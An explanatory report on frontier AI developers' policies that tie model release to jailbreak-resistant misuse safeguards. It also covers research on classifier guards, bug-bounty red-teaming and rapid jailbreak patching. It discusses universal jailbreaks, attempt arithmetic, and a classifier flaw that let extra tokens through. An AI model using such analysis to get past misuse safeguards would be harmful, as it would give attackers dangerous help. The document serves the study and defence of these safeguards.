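# Jailbreak-resistant safeguards as a condition for releasing frontier AI models

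## Why release came to depend on resistance to jailbreaks

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or break into computer systems. Since September 2023, several of these companies have published policies on what they will do if the tests find such an ability. Most of the policies center on a promise not to release the model until the company has added safeguards and has reason to believe they will withstand determined attempts to bypass them.

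### The vocabulary

Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its a Frontier Safety Framework. This report calls them all safety frameworks. METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, compared the existing frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve companies with one by that December. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its protections. Nine contain conditions for stopping a deployment. A full release condition is a rule that a model past a certain point may not be released until stated safeguards are good enough. It requires both elements, which only eight of the frameworks contain.

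Anthropic's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is typical. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

"Help" here means uplift, meaning how much further a person gets towards a harmful goal with the model than with other available tools. The UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models (since February 2025 the AI Security Institute), gave internet search as an example of such a tool. Companies have picked different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) uses the tools of 2023, while a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic published in 2026 uses whatever attackers already have on the day of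 the assessment. Under a moving baseline, unlike a fixed one, a model's uplift can fall to zero as rival models acquire the same ability, even though the model behaves exactly as before. Anthropic's example is the software flaw Log4Shell. A model tricked into finding it in December 2021 would have given attackers something new, but every scanner now detects it, so a model that finds it today adds nothing.

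Misuse safeguards are measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. Classifier guards are separate AI models that read inputs and outputs in real time and block harmful exchanges. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents one that rescores the reply at every token (a word or piece of a word), so it can stop an answer partway through. Other safeguards include slower monitoring of past conversations, account bans, and access controls that determine who may use the model.

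Safeguards also produce false positives by blocking legitimate requests. A safeguard that blocked every request would be secure but useless, so Sharma and colleagues list a low false-positive rate among the requirements for a usable defence. Some developers deliberately accept more false positives. Anthropic has described setting its classifiers to trigger on requests that it knows are likely harmless, because classifiers that block only clearly dangerous requests will miss some harmful ones.

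A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its misuse safeguards, and red-teaming is testing in which people or programs try to defeat those safeguards. Red-teamers measure their success against a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or classifiers, which answers everything. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading each answer obtained by a jailbreak from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the helpful-only model gives.

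### From dangerous ability to testing by attack

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two ways of arguing that a model is safe from misuse. The developer can show that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm or, failing that, that its safeguards have withstood red-teaming. For years the first argument was enough, since a model that knows little about pathogens, for example, needs no safeguards on that subject. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, or the developer can no longer rule out that it has, the first argument no longer works, and safety depends on whether the safeguards keep the public from using the dangerous ability.

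The share of harmful requests that a model refuses is a poor measure of its safeguards, because it describes the average request, while attackers choose their words, try again when they fail, and keep whatever works. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would have succeeded only about 7% of the time. In that case, a developer could truthfully report that its safeguards stopped 93% of attacks, even though an attacker with ten attempts would get past them about half the time.

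Averages can also overstate how often attacks succeed. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that sent harmful requests, unchanged, many times. When the check for success looked only for phrases of refusal, the attack appeared to succeed 100% of the time. The figure fell to 50% when another AI model judged whether the answers were useful, and an informal manual review put it at 42%. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. A single percentage can therefore hide what a persistent attacker would get, and it can also count useless answers as breaches.

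A developer needs to know how well its safeguards work in the worst case, or as near to it as anyone can test, and the only direct way to find out is to have capable people attack them. Google DeepMind gives its red team extra advantages because a real attacker may put in much more effort than a tester. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the staff who build the defences, so that the two do not share blind spots. In the scheme proposed by Clymer and colleagues, the developer converts the red team's results into an estimate of risk and does not deploy the model if the estimate is above a threshold fixed beforehand. Testing continues after release, since new jailbreaks appear and more people start looking for them. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that without a threshold, nobody can tell from red-teaming results what to decide.

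In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the AI Security Institute, Xander Davies reported that every frontier model the team had tested could be jailbroken. If the release condition were that no jailbreak exists, no company could meet it. But Davies also found that the effort required varied widely. The time some models resisted jailbreaking rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, and a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful content took ten minutes. A workable condition therefore has to be based on how much work an attacker must do and how much the attacker gains from it.

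### The arithmetic of attempts

An illustration with invented numbers shows why some jailbreaks matter far more than others. Suppose that each attempt to get a forbidden answer succeeds 1% of the time, and that attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which for 300 attempts comes to about 95%. Safeguards that stop 99 attempts in 100 will almost certainly give way to somebody prepared to ask 300 times.

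But one answer is rarely enough to make a weapon. Suppose the project needs 30 good answers. (Anthropic's threat model for its 2025 safeguards assumes dozens of queries over weeks or months.) If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, getting 30 answers takes 3,000 attempts on average, of which 2,970 fail. That many failures are hard to hide, because classifier guards log what they block, and a developer can close an account that has been blocked hundreds of times. In the hypothetical system that Clymer and colleagues describe, identity checks make it difficult to open another account, so each ban also delays the attacker.

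If the same attacker has a single method that works 90% of the time on any question in the field, he needs about 33 attempts, of which about three will fail. That is a 90-fold drop in attempts but a nearly 900-fold drop in failures, which are most likely to give him away. His traffic now looks much like that of a student who has had a few questions refused.

Such a method is a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful questions in a domain. Davies compares it to a recipe, as opposed to a one-off occasion when a model says something it should not. Sharma and colleagues argue that this kind of jailbreak is the most likely to turn a novice into a threat, because it works reliably, covers the many separate steps of a technical process, and draws out specific detail where a lesser jailbreak might yield generalities. Reliability matters especially to a novice, who, unlike the attacker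 in the illustration, often can't recognize a good answer. If the failures are plausible but wrong instructions instead of refusals, he can't pick out the one in a hundred that is right.

Real attempts are not independent, and treating them as if they were can make the estimate too low or too high. If every request were equally hard, the chance of still having failed would shrink exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses experiments in which average success over a set of harmful prompts approached certainty much more slowly, along a power law. A mixture of easy and hard requests can produce that pattern, because the hard ones keep failing long after the easy ones have succeeded. For an attacker who needs all 30 answers, the hardest few take up most of the attempts, and 3,000 is then too low an estimate. But attackers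 also learn. Someone who notices which phrasing nearly worked has better odds on the next try, and if he finds one that works across questions, he no longer has to search separately for each answer.

This is roughly how the companies came to focus on universal jailbreaks. When Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in May 2025, it said they did not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that even a universal jailbreak is unlikely to help an attacker much if it badly degrades the model's answers.

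Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary in strictness. Sharma and colleagues require that the method work on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), requires that it work on more than three quarters of them. Clymer and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a universal jailbreak is a procedure, automatic or trivially easy to carry out, that turns any question into one the model answers just as it would with no restrictions. A developer could therefore report in good faith that nobody had found a universal jailbreak under Clymer and colleagues' definition while testers had one that met FAR.AI's.

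The weakest point in the case for focusing on universal jailbreaks is the assumption that a project needs 30 answers. If it needs only one, an attacker without a universal jailbreak needs 100 attempts on average, which can be spread over a few weeks without drawing much notice. Anthropic conceded in 2025 that its protection was lower against threats that need only a little guidance, and that a novice might get a usable plan in a short session and carry it out alone. It judged this less likely than a long project with the model's help, but said it was not certain. That judgement seems reasonable for biological weapons, where the work is slow and most of the steps can go wrong, but it applies less well to computer security. Anthropic allows in its 2026 draft scale that a narrow or unreliable jailbreak may deserve a severe rating if it uncovers one new critical flaw in widely used software.

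### When the developer loses control of the model

Everything so far applies to attackers who reach the model through the developer's own service, where the classifier guards, monitoring and account bans operate. These safeguards are not part of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on other machines without these protections, and can train it further until it no longer refuses requests. In the illustration, an attacker with the weights would need only computing time to make the 3,000 attempts, and nobody would be watching the failures.

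When Anthropic wrote its policy, it warned in a footnote to the red-teaming requirement that the tests may be "difficult or impossible" to pass if a developer releases the weights or lets untrusted users fine-tune the model without supervision. Anthropic reprinted the footnote in 2025.

Model weights can be stolen or deliberately published. Eleven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison include security measures against theft of weights in their frameworks. Securing weights is a separate discipline from resisting jailbreaks, and the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* leave it out of scope. Publication is the harder case for the argument, because some developers routinely release weights and one company's restraint does not bind another. The *International AI Safety Report* estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by less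 than a year. If that gap holds, even flawless safeguards on a closed model would keep a given ability out of general reach for only months, unless the developers of open models hold back too.

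## How the release condition was written, 2023 to 2025

### Anthropic's promise to pass

In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, was working with the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a general model for what it called responsible scaling policies. Anthropic (2023) published a similar policy of its own on September 19, after taking substantial advice from ARC Evals on the commitments.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at ASL-2. An ASL-2 model may know some dangerous things, but it is too unreliable to help an attacker much, or no better than a search engine. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic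 used "catastrophic" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

When Anthropic announced the policy, it promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model if world-class red-teamers found "any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk". It contrasted this with a commitment merely to perform red-teaming, which would let a company release a model whatever the testers found. Anthropic would have to hold the model back until the testers found no such risk, and it made the promise without knowing whether anyone could build safeguards that good. It accepted that compliance might require research breakthroughs. It expected the ASL-3 commitments to become "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two, and it committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a long delay.

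Under the full policy, experts working with prompt engineers had to try and fail to get sufficiently good information from the system often enough to significantly enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic expected the testing to take at least many dozens of hours per topic, and the topics had to include cybersecurity and extreme CBRN risks. The testers would attack the model with its refusal training and misuse detection in place, because the aim was to find out what harm a user could do in practice. Anthropic also suggested controlled experiments in which some people with the expertise of likely attackers would have the model and others would not.

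Anthropic worded the pass mark inconsistently. In the policy's overview, it promised not to deploy a model until red-teaming found "no risk of catastrophe", which no finite test can show. The detailed version is more workable because it refers to how often testers get dangerous information, which allows for a system that occasionally fails.

Red-teaming was one of several ASL-3 deployment measures. Anthropic also promised to:

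- test every form in which it offered the model, including any service that lets customers fine-tune it;
- run classifiers to detect attempts at catastrophic misuse, and keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days;
- log and monitor its own staff's use of the model in the same way;
- give dangerous capabilities only to small groups of vetted users with a good reason, such as cancer researchers;
- exchange red-teaming results and reports of serious threats with other developers;
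- fix newly discovered jailbreaks promptly.

Anthropic called the last of these "maximum jailbreak response times" in a summary table, but the detailed text gives no number of hours or days. Its example of a limit is half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur. If a weapons project needed ten weeks of help from the model, the company would have five weeks to fix the jailbreak. For an attack on computer systems, the same rule might allow only hours. The deadline therefore depends on Anthropic's own estimate of how quickly attackers can work.

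Anthropic also decided to leave other companies' dangerous models out of the baseline when measuring the risk from its own, since otherwise each company could excuse its model by pointing to the others. It reserved the right to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, but would consult governments first. Its example was a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help defend against.

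### OpenAI's scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI's first rule, published three months later in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), relied on risk scores. OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy. It would rate the model both without safeguards and with them. With safeguards, a model had to score medium or below for OpenAI to deploy it, and high or below for OpenAI to continue developing it.

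For CBRN weapons, a model rated medium helps experts create a known threat. One rated high gives the same kind of help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, or enables an expert to develop a new threat. OpenAI could still release a model rated high before safeguards if the safeguards brought its second score down to medium.

To get the second score, OpenAI planned to rerun the evaluations on the model with its safeguards in place. This score would have the same weakness as any refusal rate. A model might answer 80% of the questions in a test on pathogens before refusal training and only 2% afterwards, yet an attacker with a good jailbreak might still get answers to close to 80% of them. OpenAI intended to look for the "worst known case", which could include jailbreaks, but it did not specify how much effort to put into the search. When it replaced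 the framework in 2025, OpenAI called this method flawed.

A company could also meet the rule without making its safeguards resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI noted that restricting a model to trusted parties might be an effective mitigation, so a dangerous model could qualify for release if few people had access to it.

OpenAI's Preparedness team would produce the scores and send them to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from across the company. The chief executive, or someone he chose, would make the final decision and could act without waiting for the group. The board could reverse that decision. OpenAI also promised that qualified independent auditors would either reproduce its evaluations or review its methods.

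Early reactions were mostly favourable. A commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, welcomed OpenAI's decision to make deployment depend on the results of a risk assessment, under rules set in advance. The rule lasted more than a year. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) still described a score of medium or below as the condition for deployment.

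### The Seoul commitments and Google DeepMind's framework

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit and to define the level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

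The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds and evidence. They turned a practice of a few developers into an expectation for the whole industry without settling how well safeguards had to work. Anthropic soon said that its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) would help it meet these commitments, among other undertakings.

Google DeepMind had published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit. Google DeepMind calls the framework's capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The 2024 version described several levels of deployment safeguards. At one of the stricter levels, Google DeepMind would set a robustness target and deploy the model only after red-teaming had shown that the safeguards met it.

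In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced these levels with a procedure. When a model reached a threshold, staff would develop and test safeguards for it, then write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. General release could go ahead only after a corporate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The September 2025 revision kept the procedure, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, and extended safety cases to some large-scale internal deployments.

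### Anthropic's rewrite of October 2024

Anthropic's 2024 policy introduced the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which requires safeguards to be robust to persistent attempts to misuse a dangerous capability. Red-teaming must now show that attackers with realistic access and resources are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that would greatly increase their ability to cause catastrophic harm, compared with other available tools.

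Under the 2023 wording, a model could pass only if expert testers failed to get past its safeguards. The new wording allows a model to pass even if they succeed, provided Anthropic can show that real attackers probably wouldn't manage the same thing, or wouldn't manage it reliably. This fits the view that universal jailbreaks matter most, and it is more realistic, since capable testers usually find some way through. But someone now has to estimate how much skill and patience real attackers have before the red team's findings can count for or against release.

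Anthropic also changed how much help matters, from help that "significantly" enables misuse to help that "greatly" increases the attacker's ability. It dropped the estimate of many dozens of hours. In a footnote, it declined to specify how long red-teamers must work, how much access they need or what result counts as a failure.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required red-teaming for any ASL-3 model to cover cybersecurity, but under the 2024 policy only the CBRN threshold triggered the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities to keep assessing, because it was not yet clear where to set a threshold or which safeguards a model would need. A model could therefore become very capable at hacking without triggering the release condition, unless Anthropic revised the policy first. Anthropic also set a threshold for models that could automate AI research,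 but reaching it required better protection of the model's weights and did not trigger the deployment standard.

To meet the standard, Anthropic has to satisfy seven criteria:

1. Threat modelling. Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has identified the important threats and the ways in which an attacker could misuse the system, and must revise this account over time.
2. Defence in depth. It must build several layers of protection, each designed to catch attempts that get past the others.
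3. Red-teaming. It must show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently from any generally accessible system.
4. Rapid remediation. It must show that it will find and fix jailbreaks before they meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. The example from 2023, half the time in which harm could occur, is gone.
5. Monitoring. It must state in advance what evidence would show that the system is operating within the accepted range of risk, and must review the system regularly. Reports from people paid to find jailbreaks are one possible source of evidence.
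6. Trusted users. It must set criteria for giving vetted users a version with fewer safeguards, and must show that other controls, such as vetting and logging, provide equivalent assurance.
7. Third-party environments. It must document how the model will meet the other criteria when a partner runs it on a system with different safeguards.

The criteria work together, so a successful attack in testing does not by itself show that the whole system fails the standard. A classifier may block a jailbreak that gets past the refusal training, and if a jailbreak gets past both, Anthropic may notice and patch it within days.

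Anthropic sets out its evidence in a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the evidence is sufficient. If they decide to deploy the model, they must first share the decision and the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The policy does not require either body to approve the decision. Anthropic must review its approval of the safeguards at least once a year.

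If Anthropic can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it must act as though the model has. Anthropic relied on this rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. If the required safeguards aren't ready, it may use temporary measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain answers or switching to a weaker model for questions in a dangerous field. If those measures are inadequate, it must withdraw the model, though it expected to do this only rarely.

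The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on May 14, 2025 kept the seven criteria. Its main change was to the security standard, which no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that its CBRN threat models involve many people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to lead to this than stolen weights. The argument makes resistance to jailbreaks even more important, since Anthropic was relying on it to justify a narrower defence against theft.

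Under a footnote in the 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk for the world, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate. The footnote is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in 2023, when it refused to count other companies' language models in the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom.

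### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the beta on April 15. It dropped the low and medium ratings and kept two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model must also meet that standard during development, and OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet it.

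Until then, OpenAI wrote, its most advanced models had not been capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards. OpenAI had therefore never needed working safeguards to meet the 2023 rule, but it now expected to need them soon.

OpenAI staff must describe the safeguards for each deployment in a Safeguards Report, which the company modelled in part on Anthropic's. The report must list the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each. It must also give evidence of how well the safeguards work, assess the remaining risk, and state any important limitations of the evidence.

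Against malicious users, the argument may use three kinds of claim:

- Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: OpenAI will catch or stop attackers before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- Trust-based access: the people who have access will not misuse the model in this way.

For each plausible route to severe harm, at least one of these claims must hold. OpenAI can therefore release a model that it knows people can jailbreak if it has good reason to think monitoring will catch them in time. Evidence for robustness can include how much red-teamers achieve with given resources, the results of public jailbreak bounties, and the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments. The last seems to be weak evidence that a new model would resist a capable group attacking it for the first time, because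 past users may not have tried as hard.

The Safety Advisory Group studies the reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. As before, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The leadership also appoints the group's members. OpenAI made its earlier promise of independent audits more conditional. It would now have outsiders test its safeguards if it judged that a deployment warranted this and good testers were available.

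OpenAI's clause on competitors is stricter than Anthropic's. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the reduction publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

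One reasonable argument for such a clause is that withholding a dangerous answer from legitimate users of OpenAI's model may prevent little harm if anyone can get it from a rival's model. But the least careful developer then sets the level of safeguards for everyone else. OpenAI's promise to stay above that level keeps it from becoming the worst, but safeguards only slightly better than a very weak rival's would satisfy the wording. It is also hard to measure how much a second source of dangerous help adds to the risk, since attackers differ in which services they can use.

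### Meta, xAI and the frameworks side by side

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025. It classes a model as high risk if the model would significantly help someone towards a catastrophic outcome, and as critical risk if the model would uniquely enable one. Meta gives only a core research team access to a high-risk model until mitigations have reduced the risk to moderate, and it stops developing a critical-risk model. OpenAI drew partly on this framework when it chose its criteria for which capabilities to track.

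xAI did set a number. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, it made deployment depend on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for help with the kinds of harm that xAI wants to prevent. An outsider with the same questions and the same rules for grading the answers could check whether a model had passed, which is not possible with a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize".

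| Developer and version | Trigger | What the safeguards must show | Who decides | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | ASL-3: a substantial increase in catastrophic misuse risk, or early autonomous abilities | Expert red-teamers fail to get help that significantly enables catastrophic misuse | The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance; the board approves changes to the policy | Extreme emergency; vetted users |
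| Anthropic, 2024 to May 2025 | The model reaches the CBRN threshold, or Anthropic can't rule this out | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get seriously dangerous help consistently | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Equivalent temporary measures; trusted users; in the 2025 text, a rival without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, 2023 | A high score before mitigation in any of four risk categories | A score of medium or below after mitigation | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | Restriction to trusted parties may count as mitigation |
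| OpenAI, April 2025 | High before deployment; Critical during development as well | Safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse | A rival's release without comparable safeguards, under set conditions |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The model reaches a Critical Capability Level | A safety case shows that the remaining risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
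| Meta, February 2025 | High or critical risk of a catastrophic outcome | Mitigations reduce the risk to moderate | Meta's senior leadership | A core research team may use a high-risk model |
| xAI, August 2025 | Deployment | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | xAI | Vetted, highly trusted users |

### Whether a company could fail its own test

Critics have objected that most of these standards are too vague for a company to fail. A rule that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" a risk does not specify how much risk is acceptable or how sure the company must be. Anthropic's "highly unlikely" could likewise mean one chance in twenty or one in ten thousand. At both companies, the people who interpret these words also decide whether to release the model. Where Anthropic's 2025 policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the company follows the judgement of its Responsible Scaling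 Officer or chief executive and clarifies the text later.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, made a similar complaint about the 2023 beta, although it had exceeded his expectations and he was glad it existed. He found it "very vague" in several places and thought it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game the metrics. The beta had a definite pass mark, a score of medium, but OpenAI had called its definitions of the risk levels speculative, so the reliability of the score depended on the evaluations behind it.

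The developers' main defence is that precise rules go out of date. In its record of changes, Anthropic explained that new research had made specific testing methods obsolete, and that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. Its earlier rule of testing every three months had pushed staff to run frequent evaluations instead of improving them. Anthropic wanted to specify what safeguards must achieve but remain free to change how they achieved it. OpenAI similarly described its list of safeguards and tests as illustrative, because many of the techniques needed more research.

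Anthropic had another reason for not setting a pass mark for red-teaming, which was that the right mark depends on how good its monitoring is and how fast it can respond. For example, testers might need 10 hours to find a universal jailbreak in one company's system and 40 hours in another's. If the first company finds and fixes such jailbreaks within a day and the second takes two months, the first system may be safer against a project that needs weeks of help from the model. A rule requiring 30 hours of resistance would still fail the first system and pass the second.

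xAI's number shows how a precise standard can measure the wrong thing. It is an average over a set of queries, so a company could meet the limit comfortably and still be open to a persistent attacker or a universal jailbreak.

These are good reasons for keeping a permanent number out of a policy that has to cover many models, but much weaker reasons for having no number on the day of the test. A developer could choose a pass mark for each launch, taking its monitoring and response times into account, and publish it before the red team starts. In 2025 OpenAI undertook to identify a threshold of effectiveness for each safeguard, but it did not promise to publish the thresholds. If the mark isn't fixed beforehand, the people who want to release a model can see the results before deciding what counts as good enough.

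A company could still fail a vaguely worded condition. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have to consider a written argument that the safeguards are sufficient, and it would be hard to write a convincing one if the company's own testers had found an easy universal jailbreak and nobody had a plan to fix it. Anthropic also shares summaries of its reports with staff, who can report suspected violations anonymously. These checks make a flagrant failure hard to hide inside the company, but they help much less in close cases, where the wording matters most. Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures. The reviewer could confirm that the chief executive had received and approved a Safeguards Report, but would have no mandate to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough.

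## How the condition redirected research inside the companies

When Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 Deployment Standard in October 2024, it had no safeguards likely to meet it. For most users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of its leading models at the time, refusal training was the only safeguard against dangerous answers. Sharma and colleagues tested a model with this protection against a varied set of jailbreaks seeking chemical-weapons information, and 86% of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic could not have written a convincing Safeguards Report with that result. Over the next two years, its researchers built several generations of classifier guards, learned to repair them after a breach, and eventually automated the search for breaches.

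### Constitutional Classifiers

Developers need many examples of harmful and harmless conversations to train a classifier guard, but real conversations about making chemical weapons are scarce. Sharma and colleagues had language models write the examples by following a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English. Their 2025 constitution lists prohibited uses, such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. It also lists permitted uses, such as learning high-school chemistry, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat all chemistry as suspect. Borderline requests, which could come from a vaccine researcher or a weapon maker, have to count as either prohibited or permitted. For Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic put these dual-use requests in biology in a separate category and blocked them.

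The researchers then turn the constitution into a working guard:

1. A helpful-only model writes requests in every category of the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model discards any accidental refusals.
2. Software rewrites the examples in other languages and wordings and applies known kinds of jailbreak to them. A further model invents new attacks.
3. The researchers add harmless material from outside contractors and train one classifier to read what users send and another to read what the model replies.
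4. They choose the blocking thresholds that catch the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives under fixed limits.

The output classifier has the harder job, since it has to judge a reply that the model hasn't finished writing. Sharma and colleagues train it to predict, from the words so far, whether the complete reply will be harmful. Once it stops a reply it can't change its mind, so in use only the highest score so far matters. But training on the highest score alone was unstable, because each example then taught the classifier about a single token. The researchers blended the two:

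p = (1 − ω) · s + ω · m

Here, *s* is the score at the current token and *m* is the highest score so far. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 when training is three quarters complete.

To test a first version, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding flaws, through the security company HackerOne. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions on CBRN subjects and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as a helpful-only model's answer on a checklist of expected details.

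None of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five, and the best tester's reports combined answered six. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

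Many of the highest-scoring reports seem to have exploited the grading more than they defeated the safeguard. Some answers earned points for their length, and Sharma and colleagues think many were much less useful than their scores suggest. But testers were paid once an answer had half the detail, so they had little reason to push further. The estimate of hours also relies on testers' own reports, which may make it too high.

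Sharma and colleagues also used the results in a simple model of a weapons project. They assumed that an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step 60% of the time, matching the best tester's six out of ten. If a project has ten steps and the steps are independent, the chance of a detailed answer at every step is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative. An attacker's real chances may be better, because a jailbreak that works on one step is probably more likely to work on the next, and the attacker may be able to fill one or two gaps from a textbook.

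The larger problem was that the system the testers attacked refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, which was too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a version that needed less computing than the first, with a longer list of permitted uses and a smaller underlying model. In automated tests covering only chemical weapons, the new safeguards cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%. They increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

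The thousands of hours of testing and the 0.38% increase in refusals describe different systems, though people often quote them together. Red-teamers had not directly attacked the system with the 0.38% figure. That figure amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it covers only one kind of weapon. When the researchers applied the improved method to the broader CBRN constitution, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

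The paper is more convincing about which safeguard prevented harmful answers. The researchers replayed a sample of the bounty prompts against different combinations of defences. A helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. The figure is low probably because testers had disguised their questions so heavily that even an unrestricted model often misunderstood them. Refusal training reduced the rate only to 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

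### Repairing the guard after a jailbreak

Anthropic's 2024 policy also required it to find and fix jailbreaks before they gave anyone much help. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how few examples a developer needs to fix one. They doubted that a developer could build a defence that never fails, because attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

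In one method, a language model reads a single successful jailbreak, summarizes how it works, and writes variations aimed at other harmful requests. The developer retrains the input classifier on up to 1,000 of these variations mixed with harmless requests, then resets its threshold so that it blocks about as much ordinary traffic as before.

Peng and colleagues tried this with six kinds of jailbreak on three models. After the classifier had learned from a single example of each kind, the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds fell by 99.6%. The success rate of altered versions, which an attacker might try once the originals stopped working, fell by 93.6%. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, without the model-written variations, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. Using a more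 capable model to write the variations also helped, though less consistently. Text-matching rules that a model wrote to filter out the jailbreaks worked well against the original attacks but much less well against the altered ones.

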